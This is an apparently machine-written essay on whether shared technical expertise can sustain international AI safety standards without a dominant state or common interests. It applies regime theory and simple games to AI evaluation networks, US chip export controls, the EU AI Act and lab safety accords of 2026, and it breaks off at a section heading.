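# Can shared technical expertise sustain international AI safety standards without hegemony or common interests?

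## What international AI safety standards are, and what it means to sustain them

International AI safety standards are expectations shared across countries about how developers should test, oversee and limit the most capable AI systems. Most are only a few years old, and many are voluntary or still proposals. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, test them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping with biological weapons, and government institutes run their own tests. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union compare methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES in its own publications). No world authority can make any of these bodies keep to a common method, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals. The question is whether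 agreement among technical experts could sustain a standard when no dominant state enforces it and the main states want different things to begin with.

The question gained some urgency in the autumn of 2026. In September the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump then told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Gulf News, *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*), although American and Chinese officials were discussing a communication channel for AI concerns at the time. Three weeks later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call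 for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

### Regimes and organisations

Political scientists call a settled set of such expectations an international regime. In the usual definition, from Stephen Krasner (1983), a regime is the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of international relations. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), a review of the field, explains these four parts, each of which has a counterpart in AI.

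Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. One example is the belief that a model can acquire dangerous abilities its developer never intended, and that testing can reveal them. Norms state rights and obligations in general terms, such as that a developer ought to let somebody outside the company check its safety controls. Rules are specific orders or prohibitions. For example, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a rule in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that tests of a model must demonstrate internal validity (the result is not an accident of the set-up), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Decision-making procedures are the ways in which members make decisions together. In the Network, the institutes meet, compare methods and decide which practices to publish jointly.

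As Haggard and Simmons (1987) point out in *Theories of International Regimes*, principles shade into norms, and norms are hard to tell from rules. Robert Keohane, the best-known theorist of the interest-based school, proposed dropping the hierarchy and speaking only of explicit rules that governments have agreed on. But the longer definition helps with AI, where tests go out of date within months, because it distinguishes changes within a regime from the creation of a new one. On Krasner's account, a regime survives changes to its rules or procedures, but a change of principles or norms makes a new regime. Governments that replace an old hacking test with a harder one still have the same regime. If they stop believing that the point of testing is to find dangers, they have a different regime, even if they keep holding the same meetings under the same name.

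A regime is a set of expectations, so it differs from an organisation, which can hire staff, convene meetings and issue documents. Many regimes have an organisation to serve them. The Network is therefore not itself a regime, but the practices it writes down could become part of one if governments came to expect them of each other and to object when somebody ignored them. States can also cooperate without a regime. Haggard and Simmons give the example of the 1978 Bonn summit, where the advanced industrial states adopted a joint package of measures without an established regime. A single Chinese-American understanding about AI incidents would be cooperation of that sort until both sides came to rely on it.

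International AI governance is currently looser than a regime. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found no institution acting as the core global regulator and described the field as a regime complex, a web of partly overlapping arrangements with no clear centre. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explained that a single body was unlikely to emerge because the problems are too varied, the actors too many, and the American, European and Chinese approaches to digital regulation too far apart. The field still fits that description at the end of 2026. Some standards may therefore last without others. For example, a standard for scoring tests could last even if a standard for limiting models never gets started.

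### Effectiveness and robustness

Hasenclever and colleagues distinguish two ways in which regimes can matter. A regime is effective if its members follow its rules and it achieves the purpose they created it for. It is robust if it survives outside challenges, such as a change in which states are powerful, and if states' earlier choices continue to constrain what they do later. An observer can judge effectiveness at a single moment but robustness only over time. To "sustain" AI safety standards means to make them robust.

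A standard can be robust without being useful. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Governments could comply fully with a standard that requires a saturated test for a decade and learn nothing about the danger the test once measured. Robustness is therefore worth having only where the standard can also be revised, which is one more reason to distinguish a change of rules from a change of principles.

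Haggard and Simmons measure the strength of a regime by compliance, particularly when complying goes against short-term self-interest. By that measure, a company that holds a model back while its competitors go ahead provides much stronger evidence than one that publishes flattering test results.

### Measurement, process and limit standards

Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose members include technology companies and research groups. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares current AI policy with regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. Road safety standards include measurements (such as crash tests), processes (such as yearly inspections) and limits (such as speed limits). AI safety standards divide into the same three kinds, and complying becomes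 more burdensome from measurements to processes to limits.

A measurement standard is an agreed way to test an AI system and report the result. The Network's July 2026 guide, its first best-practice document, is a current example. It followed a list of shared practices and open questions that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The guide covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It recommends that evaluators state in advance which ability they want to measure, apply the same scoring criteria to every model, and try to draw out each model's full ability, since a poorly prompted model can look weaker than it is.

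The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, or tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. These are arguably more informative about safety than the tests it does cover, and the Network may take them up later. The Network's declared aim is trusted adoption of AI, of which safety is only a part. Complying with the guide takes computing power and staff time, and it leaves open whether less demanding versions of a test count as good practice.

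A process standard is an agreed duty on developers to assess, document, disclose or submit to review. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has this form, though it is national and voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and use;
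- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump described it as morally binding. Following it involves more than paying salaries and auditors' fees, because companies also have to show outside reviewers information they would rather keep private. When Anthropic opened internal data to the nonprofit evaluator METR in 2026, it redacted a good deal of the resulting report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder as saying that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

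A limit standard is an agreed bound on what a developer may train, deploy or release. For the most capable models, the leading examples are still proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) suggests evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards adequate before passing each threshold. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would lie, who would check, and what would follow a breach, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a legislative plan that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It might also make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop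 a more advanced one. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to ban superintelligent AI.

Complying with these standards means giving up a product or a lead over a rival, which is a far greater loss than any spending on scoring criteria. OpenAI writes that its decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

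Limits also depend on measurement. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but objects that perplexity captures only the first stage of training. It also varies with the data a developer uses and with how its software splits text into units. The same number could therefore mean different things at two labs, much as a speed limit would fail if every manufacturer calibrated its speedometers differently. So even the most political kind of standard needs technical agreement, though such agreement cannot create the willingness to stop at the limit.

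### Coordination and collaboration problems

As compliance becomes more burdensome, the problem that states have to solve also changes. In a coordination problem, everyone wants a common rule. They may disagree on which one, but nobody has a reason to break it once it is set. For example, a driver may have preferred the left side of the road, but gains nothing by driving there after the country has settled on the right. In a collaboration problem, everyone gains from a rule, but each gains more by secretly breaking it. In a drought, every household is better off if nobody waters the garden, but each does better still by watering at night while the neighbours abstain.

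Hasenclever and colleagues class the distribution of radio frequencies as a coordination problem, and trade and collective security as collaboration problems. The two kinds of problem need different institutions. Coordination rules are largely self-enforcing, and a state that breaks one does so publicly because it dislikes the terms and wants others to notice. Collaboration rules need an exact definition of a breach and a way to detect breaches, often an organisation that gathers information on who is complying.

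Measurement standards are mostly a matter of coordination. Institutes in London and Singapore both benefit if their results are comparable, and neither gains by secretly scoring in another way. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, stresses the benefit of comparable results. The developers whose models the institutes test, however, could gain by training on a test's questions, because a model scores higher on questions it has already seen. This is why the Network's guide suggests keeping questions or answers private.

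Limit standards are almost purely a collaboration problem. OpenAI complains of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and any household in the drought faces the same uncertainty about its neighbours. Process standards fall in between, since outsiders can easily see that a company has hired an auditor but find it much harder to tell how thorough the auditor was. Experts' success in agreeing on scoring methods therefore does not show that they could sustain a limit.

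### Who explains regimes, and who would make this one

Theories of regimes fall into three schools. Realists explain regimes by power. In the simplest version, that power belongs to a hegemon, a state strong enough to supply or impose the rules largely by itself. Neoliberals explain regimes by common interests that states can realise only together. Cognitivists explain them by knowledge, because what a state takes its interests to be depends on what it believes. An epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and a shared policy aim, can change those beliefs. Tallberg and colleagues recommend applying all three approaches to AI, and note that networks of computer programmers have already influenced the norms around several AI technologies.

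These experts work at frontier labs, private evaluators and government institutes. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the models, the data and much of the technical knowledge, along with the strongest commercial stake in what a standard requires. Private evaluators such as METR test models or review a lab's work from outside, as far as the lab gives them access. Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar work with official standing. CAISI had "safety" in its name until 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026).

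Formal standards bodies are older and slower. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish joint technical standards under the label ISO/IEC. Companies adopt these voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. Government institutes can contribute to the work of standards bodies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes how a consortium under NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, prepares early texts called "zero drafts" to submit to standards bodies led by the private sector. The United Nations has added a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment of AI in July 2026. The panel can inform governments but does not set standards for them.

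### Three tests

Whether expertise sustains a standard comes down to three tests.

Experts have to agree on what to measure, which result would count as dangerous, and what a developer should do about it, not just share a general concern. The agreement also has to include experts from the states that matter. Through its guide, the Network shares knowledge of automated testing among its ten members, which do not include China.

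A signature or a speech is weak evidence that a state has adopted a standard the experts agree on. The evidence is stronger if the government writes the standard into law or makes it a condition of its own purchases, and stronger still if it holds a domestic company to the standard when the company objects.

One test of whether a standard is sustained is whether it lasts when power or interests shift, as they might after a change of government, a rival's sudden lead, or the development of a model so profitable that delay is hard to accept. Lasting in calm conditions proves little, since a strong state may happen to favour the standard or keeping it may burden nobody. The knowledge-based explanation gains support only from cases in which the standard lost that state's backing, or became more burdensome, and governments kept to it because they still believed what the experts had told them.

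## The power-based answer: standards last when strong states back them

Realists doubt that standards often outlive the power behind them. In their view, states follow international rules because a strong state pays for them or makes breaking them unprofitable. If that state weakens or loses interest, the rules decay, though sometimes after a delay. On this account, experts may draft the rules but do not keep them in force.

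### A dominant state pays for the rules

The best-known version, hegemonic stability theory, began as an explanation of the Great Depression. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy needed one state to stabilise it, and that between the wars Britain was no longer able to do so and the United States was not yet willing. This stability is a public good because no state can be excluded from its benefits, and one state's benefiting from it doesn't reduce what is available to the rest. Each state is therefore tempted to let another provide it.

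As Hasenclever and colleagues explain, Kindleberger was applying Mancur Olson's theory of groups. Olson held that large groups fail to provide public goods unless somebody coerces or rewards the members. A small group can do better, particularly if one member values the good enough to provide it alone. Britain and later the United States played that role in the world economy, and Kindleberger worried more about too little leadership than too much domination.

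Other scholars extended the argument from economic stability to rules in general. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), argued that a dominant state writes rules that suit it, and that those rules last as long as they match the distribution of power. But states grow at different rates, and dominance becomes more expensive over time. Eventually a rising state wants different rules and is strong enough to press for them, which historically has often meant war.

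In 1976, Krasner used trade history to test a related claim, that trade is most open when one state is dominant. The claim fitted about half of the six periods he examined between 1820 and the 1970s. In the others, policy lagged behind changes in power. Britain kept its markets open after it had lost its lead, while the United States protected its own when it was already strong enough to lead. These lags matter for AI because habit alone may keep a standard in place for a few years after its sponsor loses interest.

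According to hegemonic stability theory, states may cooperate under rules, but they will not share the burden of making and enforcing them. In AI, any institute can follow a published testing guide without having paid for it, so the guide is close to a public good. On this theory, the hegemon has to pay for the staff and computing power that keep the guide up to date, and confront the governments and companies that ignore it.

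The power-based theory has done badly as a general explanation. Studies of the Arctic and of East-West relations found several regimes that formed without a hegemon. Duncan Snidal also objected in 1985 that the theory had taken too little from Olson. It left out the groups that fall between those with one generous member and those too large to act together. These middle groups are small enough for each member to notice whether the others are contributing.

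Suppose, using invented numbers, that maintaining a set of AI tests costs 10 a year and the tests are worth 12 to the United States, 4 to Britain and 2 to Japan. The United States will pay for them alone. If the tests' value to the United States falls to 7, no country will pay alone, but they are worth 11 to the United States and Britain together. The two could pay 6.5 and 3.5 respectively, leaving each 0.5 ahead. Britain now has a stronger reason to contribute than it had under American dominance, because the tests end if it stops paying, while Japan still benefits without contributing.

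Snidal used this reasoning to explain why the United States, Japan and Germany could go on cooperating as American dominance receded. Existing regimes help because they already provide a place to meet and a text to start from. Two or three well-funded institutes would probably be enough to sustain shared AI testing methods. A limit on the most capable models would need the support of every state that hosts a leading developer, which means at least the United States and China. Those are few enough states for this kind of cooperation, so the obstacles are what the two want and whether each could tell that the other was complying.

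### Choosing between two good rules

Krasner made a different case for power in 1991. Theorists of common interests tend to ask how states can reach an agreement that benefits them all. Krasner pointed out that there are usually several such agreements, and none can be changed to help one state without hurting another. States then disagree over which to choose, and the stronger one tends to get its choice.

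Imagine that America and Europe both want a common standard for testing AI models, but each would rather use its own. In the table, the first number is America's payoff and the second is Europe's.

| | Europe adopts the American standard | Europe adopts the European standard |
|---|---|---|
| **America adopts the American standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **America adopts the European standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

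This is a coordination problem, so either standard is stable once both sides use it. If both use the American standard, Europe would prefer that both used its own, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0.

Each side does better by agreeing to the other's standard than by leaving the matter unsettled. Suppose that each has to choose without seeing the other's choice. In the equilibrium where both options are equally good for each side, given how the other chooses, each picks its own standard three times out of five. Their choices then differ 52% of the time, and each side can expect a payoff of only 1.2, compared with 2 if both adopted the standard it likes less. A weaker state may therefore accept and keep rules it dislikes without being persuaded that they are right.

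Krasner identified three ways in which a strong state can get the outcome it prefers.

America could also choose who plays first, starting with a partner that also ranks the American standard first. The two would agree at once, getting 3 each, and Europe would later choose between 2 for adopting that standard and 0 for refusing it. Something like this happens whenever a government founds a body and picks the first members. NIST credits the American centre, CAISI, with founding the Network in 2024, and China has never been a member.

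A state can benefit from moving first. If America adopts its standard and Europe believes the decision is irrevocable, Europe's best reply is to follow, and the reverse is true if Europe moves first. CAISI has the advantage of an early draft. According to NIST, the Network's preliminary consensus on automated testing reflected many of the centre's efforts, including draft practices it had recently released for comment. NIST has an interest in saying this, and the draft may also have been good. But the same announcement says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and lists its aims there as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Krasner would expect a strong state to use a technical meeting to pursue its interests in this way.

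America can change the payoffs with a threat or a promise. Suppose it threatens a trade penalty worth 2 if Europe insists on its own standard. Agreement on the European standard now yields 2 for America and 1 for Europe, which is worse for both than the 3 and 2 they get from the American standard. Europe therefore has reason to accept the American standard, although its opinion of the two tests hasn't changed. A promise is harder to design. Both agreements are worth 5 in total, so America can't compensate Europe out of the gains from the American standard and still come out ahead. It would need to offer something from another field that it can easily give up and that Europe values highly.

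A strong state can also threaten to leave an agreement, and the side that needs the agreement less has the better bargaining position. If America's home market is so large that it would get 1.5 with no common standard, then it would lose 0.5 by leaving the European one, while Europe would lose 3.

Rules can nevertheless give weak states some leverage. Krasner's own case was the allocation of radio frequencies and satellite positions through an organisation where every state had one vote. Developing countries used their votes, and rich countries could not ignore them completely. A later study by Kai-Uwe Schrogl found that developing countries could also unite around the regime's egalitarian principles, though change came only as their material power grew. Strong states had accepted those principles assuming they would not matter in practice. Governments that sign vague principles on AI may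 be making the same mistake.

Krasner's game fits measurement standards well, but not limits, which are a collaboration problem.

### When one side gains more than the other

In the game, Europe takes 2 and does not mind that America gets 3. Joseph Grieco argued that states often do mind, because no world government guarantees their survival and a partner may later use its larger share against them. States therefore care partly about relative gain, which is what they get from an agreement compared with what their rivals get.

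Grieco expressed this in a formula, U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the difference. If an agreement gives a state 1 and its partner 2, the agreement is worth 1 − k to the state. When k is above 1, the state is better off refusing, even though it would gain from the agreement and neither side would cheat.

The value of k is low between states that do not expect to fight each other and high between states close to war. It rises in security matters and wherever a state can turn gains into military strength or bargaining power. It falls when the states share an enemy, or when the gap in power between them is so wide that no agreement could change who is ahead.

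Most of this points to a high k between the United States and China on advanced AI. The exception is the very large American lead in computing power, but American officials do not behave as though that lead were safe. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

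Grieco tested the argument on the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of 1973 to 1979, which produced six codes on barriers other than tariffs. He chose this case because it should have favored his opponents' view, since it concerned trade rather than security and the main participants were economically interdependent and mostly military allies. If relative gains mattered there, they should matter more elsewhere.

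Some of the codes worked much better than others in the 1980s, and the difference depended mainly on the European Community and the United States. Fear of cheating did not explain it, nor did the number of participants, their level of development, how often they dealt with each other, or the size of the benefits. The codes on government procurement and technical barriers failed even though the Europeans stood to gain from them, because the Europeans feared that the United States and Japan would gain more in technologically critical industries.

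Grieco's case rests mostly on two of the six codes. The most successful codes benefited everybody without a significant relative loss to anyone, as both schools would expect. The subsidies code failed completely, but the Europeans had come to see no benefit of any kind in it, which also fits either theory. But the technical barriers code, one of the two that support his case, is closely relevant to AI because it dealt with product standards, testing and certification, and allies still let it fail.

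Otto Keck replied that relative gains prevent agreement only under restrictive conditions. A state that cares about them, but not exclusively, will still cooperate unless the gains are indivisible, side-payments are impossible, and no other issue can be linked to the deal. Take the agreement that gives a state 1 and its rival 2, and let k be 1.5. The state values the agreement at −0.5 and refuses. If the rival hands over 0.5, both get 1.5 and are better off than with no agreement. Snidal objected that Keck had assumed away cheating. Still, Grieco expected states to use side-payments, review conferences and exit clauses to keep gains in balance, so he and Keck ended up closer than they began. Both thought that concern about relative gains makes institutions more necessary.

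For AI, the most obvious side-payment the United States could offer China is chips, which are easy to count and ship, whereas a few months' lead in a decisive technology is hard to divide. Current US policy lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but nothing more advanced. Bessent says China has placed few orders because it is trying to build up its own chip industry. If so, the chips are already becoming less valuable to China as a side-payment.

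### American chips

Power in AI depends above all on computing capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is around one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. American export controls help explain the gap, because they keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

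The data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They used the size and number of the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and then estimated that the chips filling them would be equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the interval is only about an eighth. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

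These figures cover individual companies and sites, and private firms own the American machines. Washington's power over them comes from export law, which it extended in November 2026 with a rule released around the 16th. The rule took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, writes that the rule is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries.

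National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The control also applies to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them out in this way. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with exceptions for American companies.

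*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the threshold equals only about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports to them. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, and the United States could put offenders on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A data centre owner in Malaysia may see nothing wrong with a Chinese customer, but now has to weigh the rent against its future supply of American chips. The rule changes the payoffs for foreign companies in the way Krasner describes.

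The control also relies on a bold reading of American law. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to give it clearer authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A legal challenge or a new administration could therefore weaken the control even if the American lead in chips did not shrink.

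None of this is yet a safety standard, because the licences depend on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, not on whether it tests its models. Washington could make safe development a condition of supply, and few states could easily refuse, but so far it has used its power to preserve its lead. In Kindleberger's terms, the United States in 2026 looks more like it did in the 1930s than in 1945, because it is strong enough to provide rules for everyone but unwilling to do so.

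### The European market

The European Union lacks comparable control over chips, but it can decide who sells AI to its residents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, including American ones. Its AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

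The Commission used the powers within a month. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes as legally binding. One set asked developers of some of the world's most advanced models about the models' safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

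The EU has market power without hegemony. A company will comply as long as European sales are worth more to it than compliance costs. It may then follow the same procedure everywhere, because a model already documented and tested for EU regulators needs little extra work for Japanese ones. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the voluntary code that helps companies show compliance. Meta has not signed, but the legal duties still apply to it in Europe.

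The EU's market power lets it keep a model away from European customers, but not stop an American or Chinese company from training the model or selling it elsewhere. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The United States can also retaliate against enforcement. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital markets law, Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". If the Commission goes easy on American AI companies after such threats, realists will have a good example of a larger power overruling a regulator's technical judgement.

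### Which AI standards strong states would back

Daniel Drezner combined several of these ideas in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He measured regulatory power by the size of a state's internal market, which made the United States and the European Union the great powers. He argued that the kind of standard that emerges depends on whether the great powers agree with each other and whether other states agree with them.

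| | The great powers largely agree | The great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Little conflict with other states** | Harmonised standards: nearly everyone adopts one rule | Rival standards: each great power recruits followers for its own rule |
| **Strong conflict with other states** | Club standards: the great powers agree among themselves and press the rule on others | Sham standards: governments sign a rule that nobody enforces |

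Drezner's examples include international finance, where a club of rich states set rules for the rest, and genetically modified food, where America and Europe promoted rival rules. In AI, the scoring of automated tests is the best candidate for harmonisation, since American, European and Asian institutes all want comparable results. Duties on developers look more like a case of rival standards. Europe has a binding law, parts of which it has postponed, while the United States has a voluntary accord with six companies. A worldwide treaty on superintelligence without American or Chinese enforcement would be what Drezner calls a sham standard, however many other governments signed it.

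China is hard to place in this scheme. Its market size and technical ability make it a great power, but if it counts as one, far fewer AI standards qualify as harmonised. If it counts as an outsider, the Network is already the beginning of a club.

Realists can therefore expect measurement standards to last where America and Europe both find them convenient, and process standards to last inside markets that somebody is prepared to police. They can also expect limits that strong states place on others to last. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find that the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies is non-proliferation combined with norms of use, as with nuclear weapons. International nuclear inspectors mostly monitor regional powers, and the great powers have never accepted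 anything as intrusive themselves. The chip rule follows that pattern, though one state imposed it without a treaty.

If the power-based account is right, scientific evidence that a limit is necessary cannot bind the United States and China to it against their will. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They do not conclude that such restrictions are impossible, and the lack of precedents is weaker evidence for a technology as new as AI. Still, a limit sustained by expertise alone would have no clear precedent.

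Power explains less about a standard's content. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The size of the European market explains why companies have to take these requirements seriously, but not how loss of control came to be included.

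## The interest-based answer: standards last when each state gains by keeping them

Neoliberals, like realists, assume that states are self-interested, but they expect states to keep useful rules even after a hegemon has declined. Robert Keohane made the best-known case for this in *After Hegemony* (1984). His functional theory explains an institution by the benefits its makers could reasonably expect from it. States create a regime because they expect to gain from it, and they keep it as long as they would be worse off without it.

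### What states get from a regime

In this theory, cooperation fails mainly because of uncertainty. Two governments may both want an agreement and still refuse to sign, because neither can count on the other's promise. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000) explain in *Integrating theories of international regimes* that a regime makes each state's behaviour easier to see. It also brings the states back together under the same rules, so each can repay good or bad conduct later.

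A regime also makes agreements easier to reach. Two institutes that already agree on how to score a test of hacking ability only have to decide what score should worry them.

Keohane emphasized reputation most. Once governments have agreed to report dangerous test results, a government that hides one breaks its word, and others will hesitate to admit it to the next agreement. The damage to its reputation can spread to other fields, because many regimes belong to wider frameworks of principles and norms.

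The same reasoning explains why a regime may outlive the conditions that produced it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an existing testing regime is worth 4 to a government and a better one would be worth 6, but the effort of negotiating the better one would offset 3 of that value. The government keeps the old regime because switching would give it a net value of only 3.

This complicates the case for expertise. If a standard outlasts its sponsor, governments may still believe what the experts told them, or they may want to avoid the expense of starting again. We can distinguish the two explanations only when somebody offers a cheap replacement, because governments that were only avoiding the expense would take it.

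Keohane's theory still presupposes common interests. A regime changes what a state gains or loses by its actions, but not what it ultimately wants. If no AI agreement would suit both Washington and Beijing better than having none, easier bargaining would only help them find that out sooner. Keohane also allowed that a hegemon often helps to found a regime, and he disagrees with the realists mostly about what happens afterwards.

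### Why slow detection can break an agreement

Common interests are not enough for cooperation, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose two states have agreed to limit the training of their most capable models. Each gets a reward R = 3 per round if both comply, and P = 1 if both ignore the limit. If one secretly breaks the limit while the other complies, the cheater gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

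Repetition can change this. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. Suppose each state complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and never complies again after that. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

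d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep the agreement.

That assumes the other state discovers the cheating after a single round. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For k = 3, d has to be at least about 0.79, and for k = 12 about 0.94. A government with d = 0.7 would comply if cheating were detected after one round but cheat if detection took two, because 0.7² is 0.49, just below the required 0.5. Slow detection alone can therefore break an agreement that both governments prefer to having none, without either becoming greedier or less patient.

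AI makes the condition harder to meet in another way. The weight d also reflects how likely a state thinks a next round is. If a government believes that a few months' lead could decide the contest permanently, it has little reason to fear later punishment.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two states that expect each other to cheat will both keep cheating. Experts otherwise have little role in this theory, but they can help meet the condition. Evaluators who detect breaches sooner make k smaller, so an agreement that would have failed may hold, even if there is no hegemon and nobody changes their mind about AI.

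### Four kinds of problem

Arthur Stein, Duncan Snidal and Michael Zürn thought Keohane had relied too heavily on the prisoner's dilemma. In their approach, called situation-structuralism, the type of problem determines how extensive an institution the states need. Zürn and Lisa Martin added two types, assurance and suasion, to coordination and collaboration. In an assurance problem, each state would willingly comply if it were sure the others would. In a suasion problem, one state does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, so they have to bribe or threaten it.

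| Problem | Why cooperation may fail | What the institution has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Assurance** | Each state doubts that the others will comply | Let states show each other what they intend |
| **Coordination** | States prefer different rules | Help them settle on one |
| **Collaboration** | Each state gains by cheating secretly | Define breaches, detect them and discourage them |
| **Suasion** | One state is better off outside | Arrange threats or payments, then watch the state that gave in |

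Zürn's example of an assurance regime is the arrangements the United States and the Soviet Union used to try to avoid an accidental war. Neither wanted one, but each needed evidence that the other felt the same. Martin's example of suasion is the Western embargo on high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc. At first the embargo's success depended almost entirely on American exports, so smaller allies could keep trading without ruining it. The United States secured their cooperation by tying Marshall Plan aid to it.

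Zürn expected regimes to form most easily for assurance problems, then for coordination, collaboration and suasion, in that order. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, researchers in Tübingen examined thirteen issues, mostly in East-West relations before 1989, and found that the type of problem explained the results well compared with rival factors. However, all thirteen issues eventually had a regime, so the study provides little evidence about problems that never get one.

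### Which kind of problem each AI standard poses

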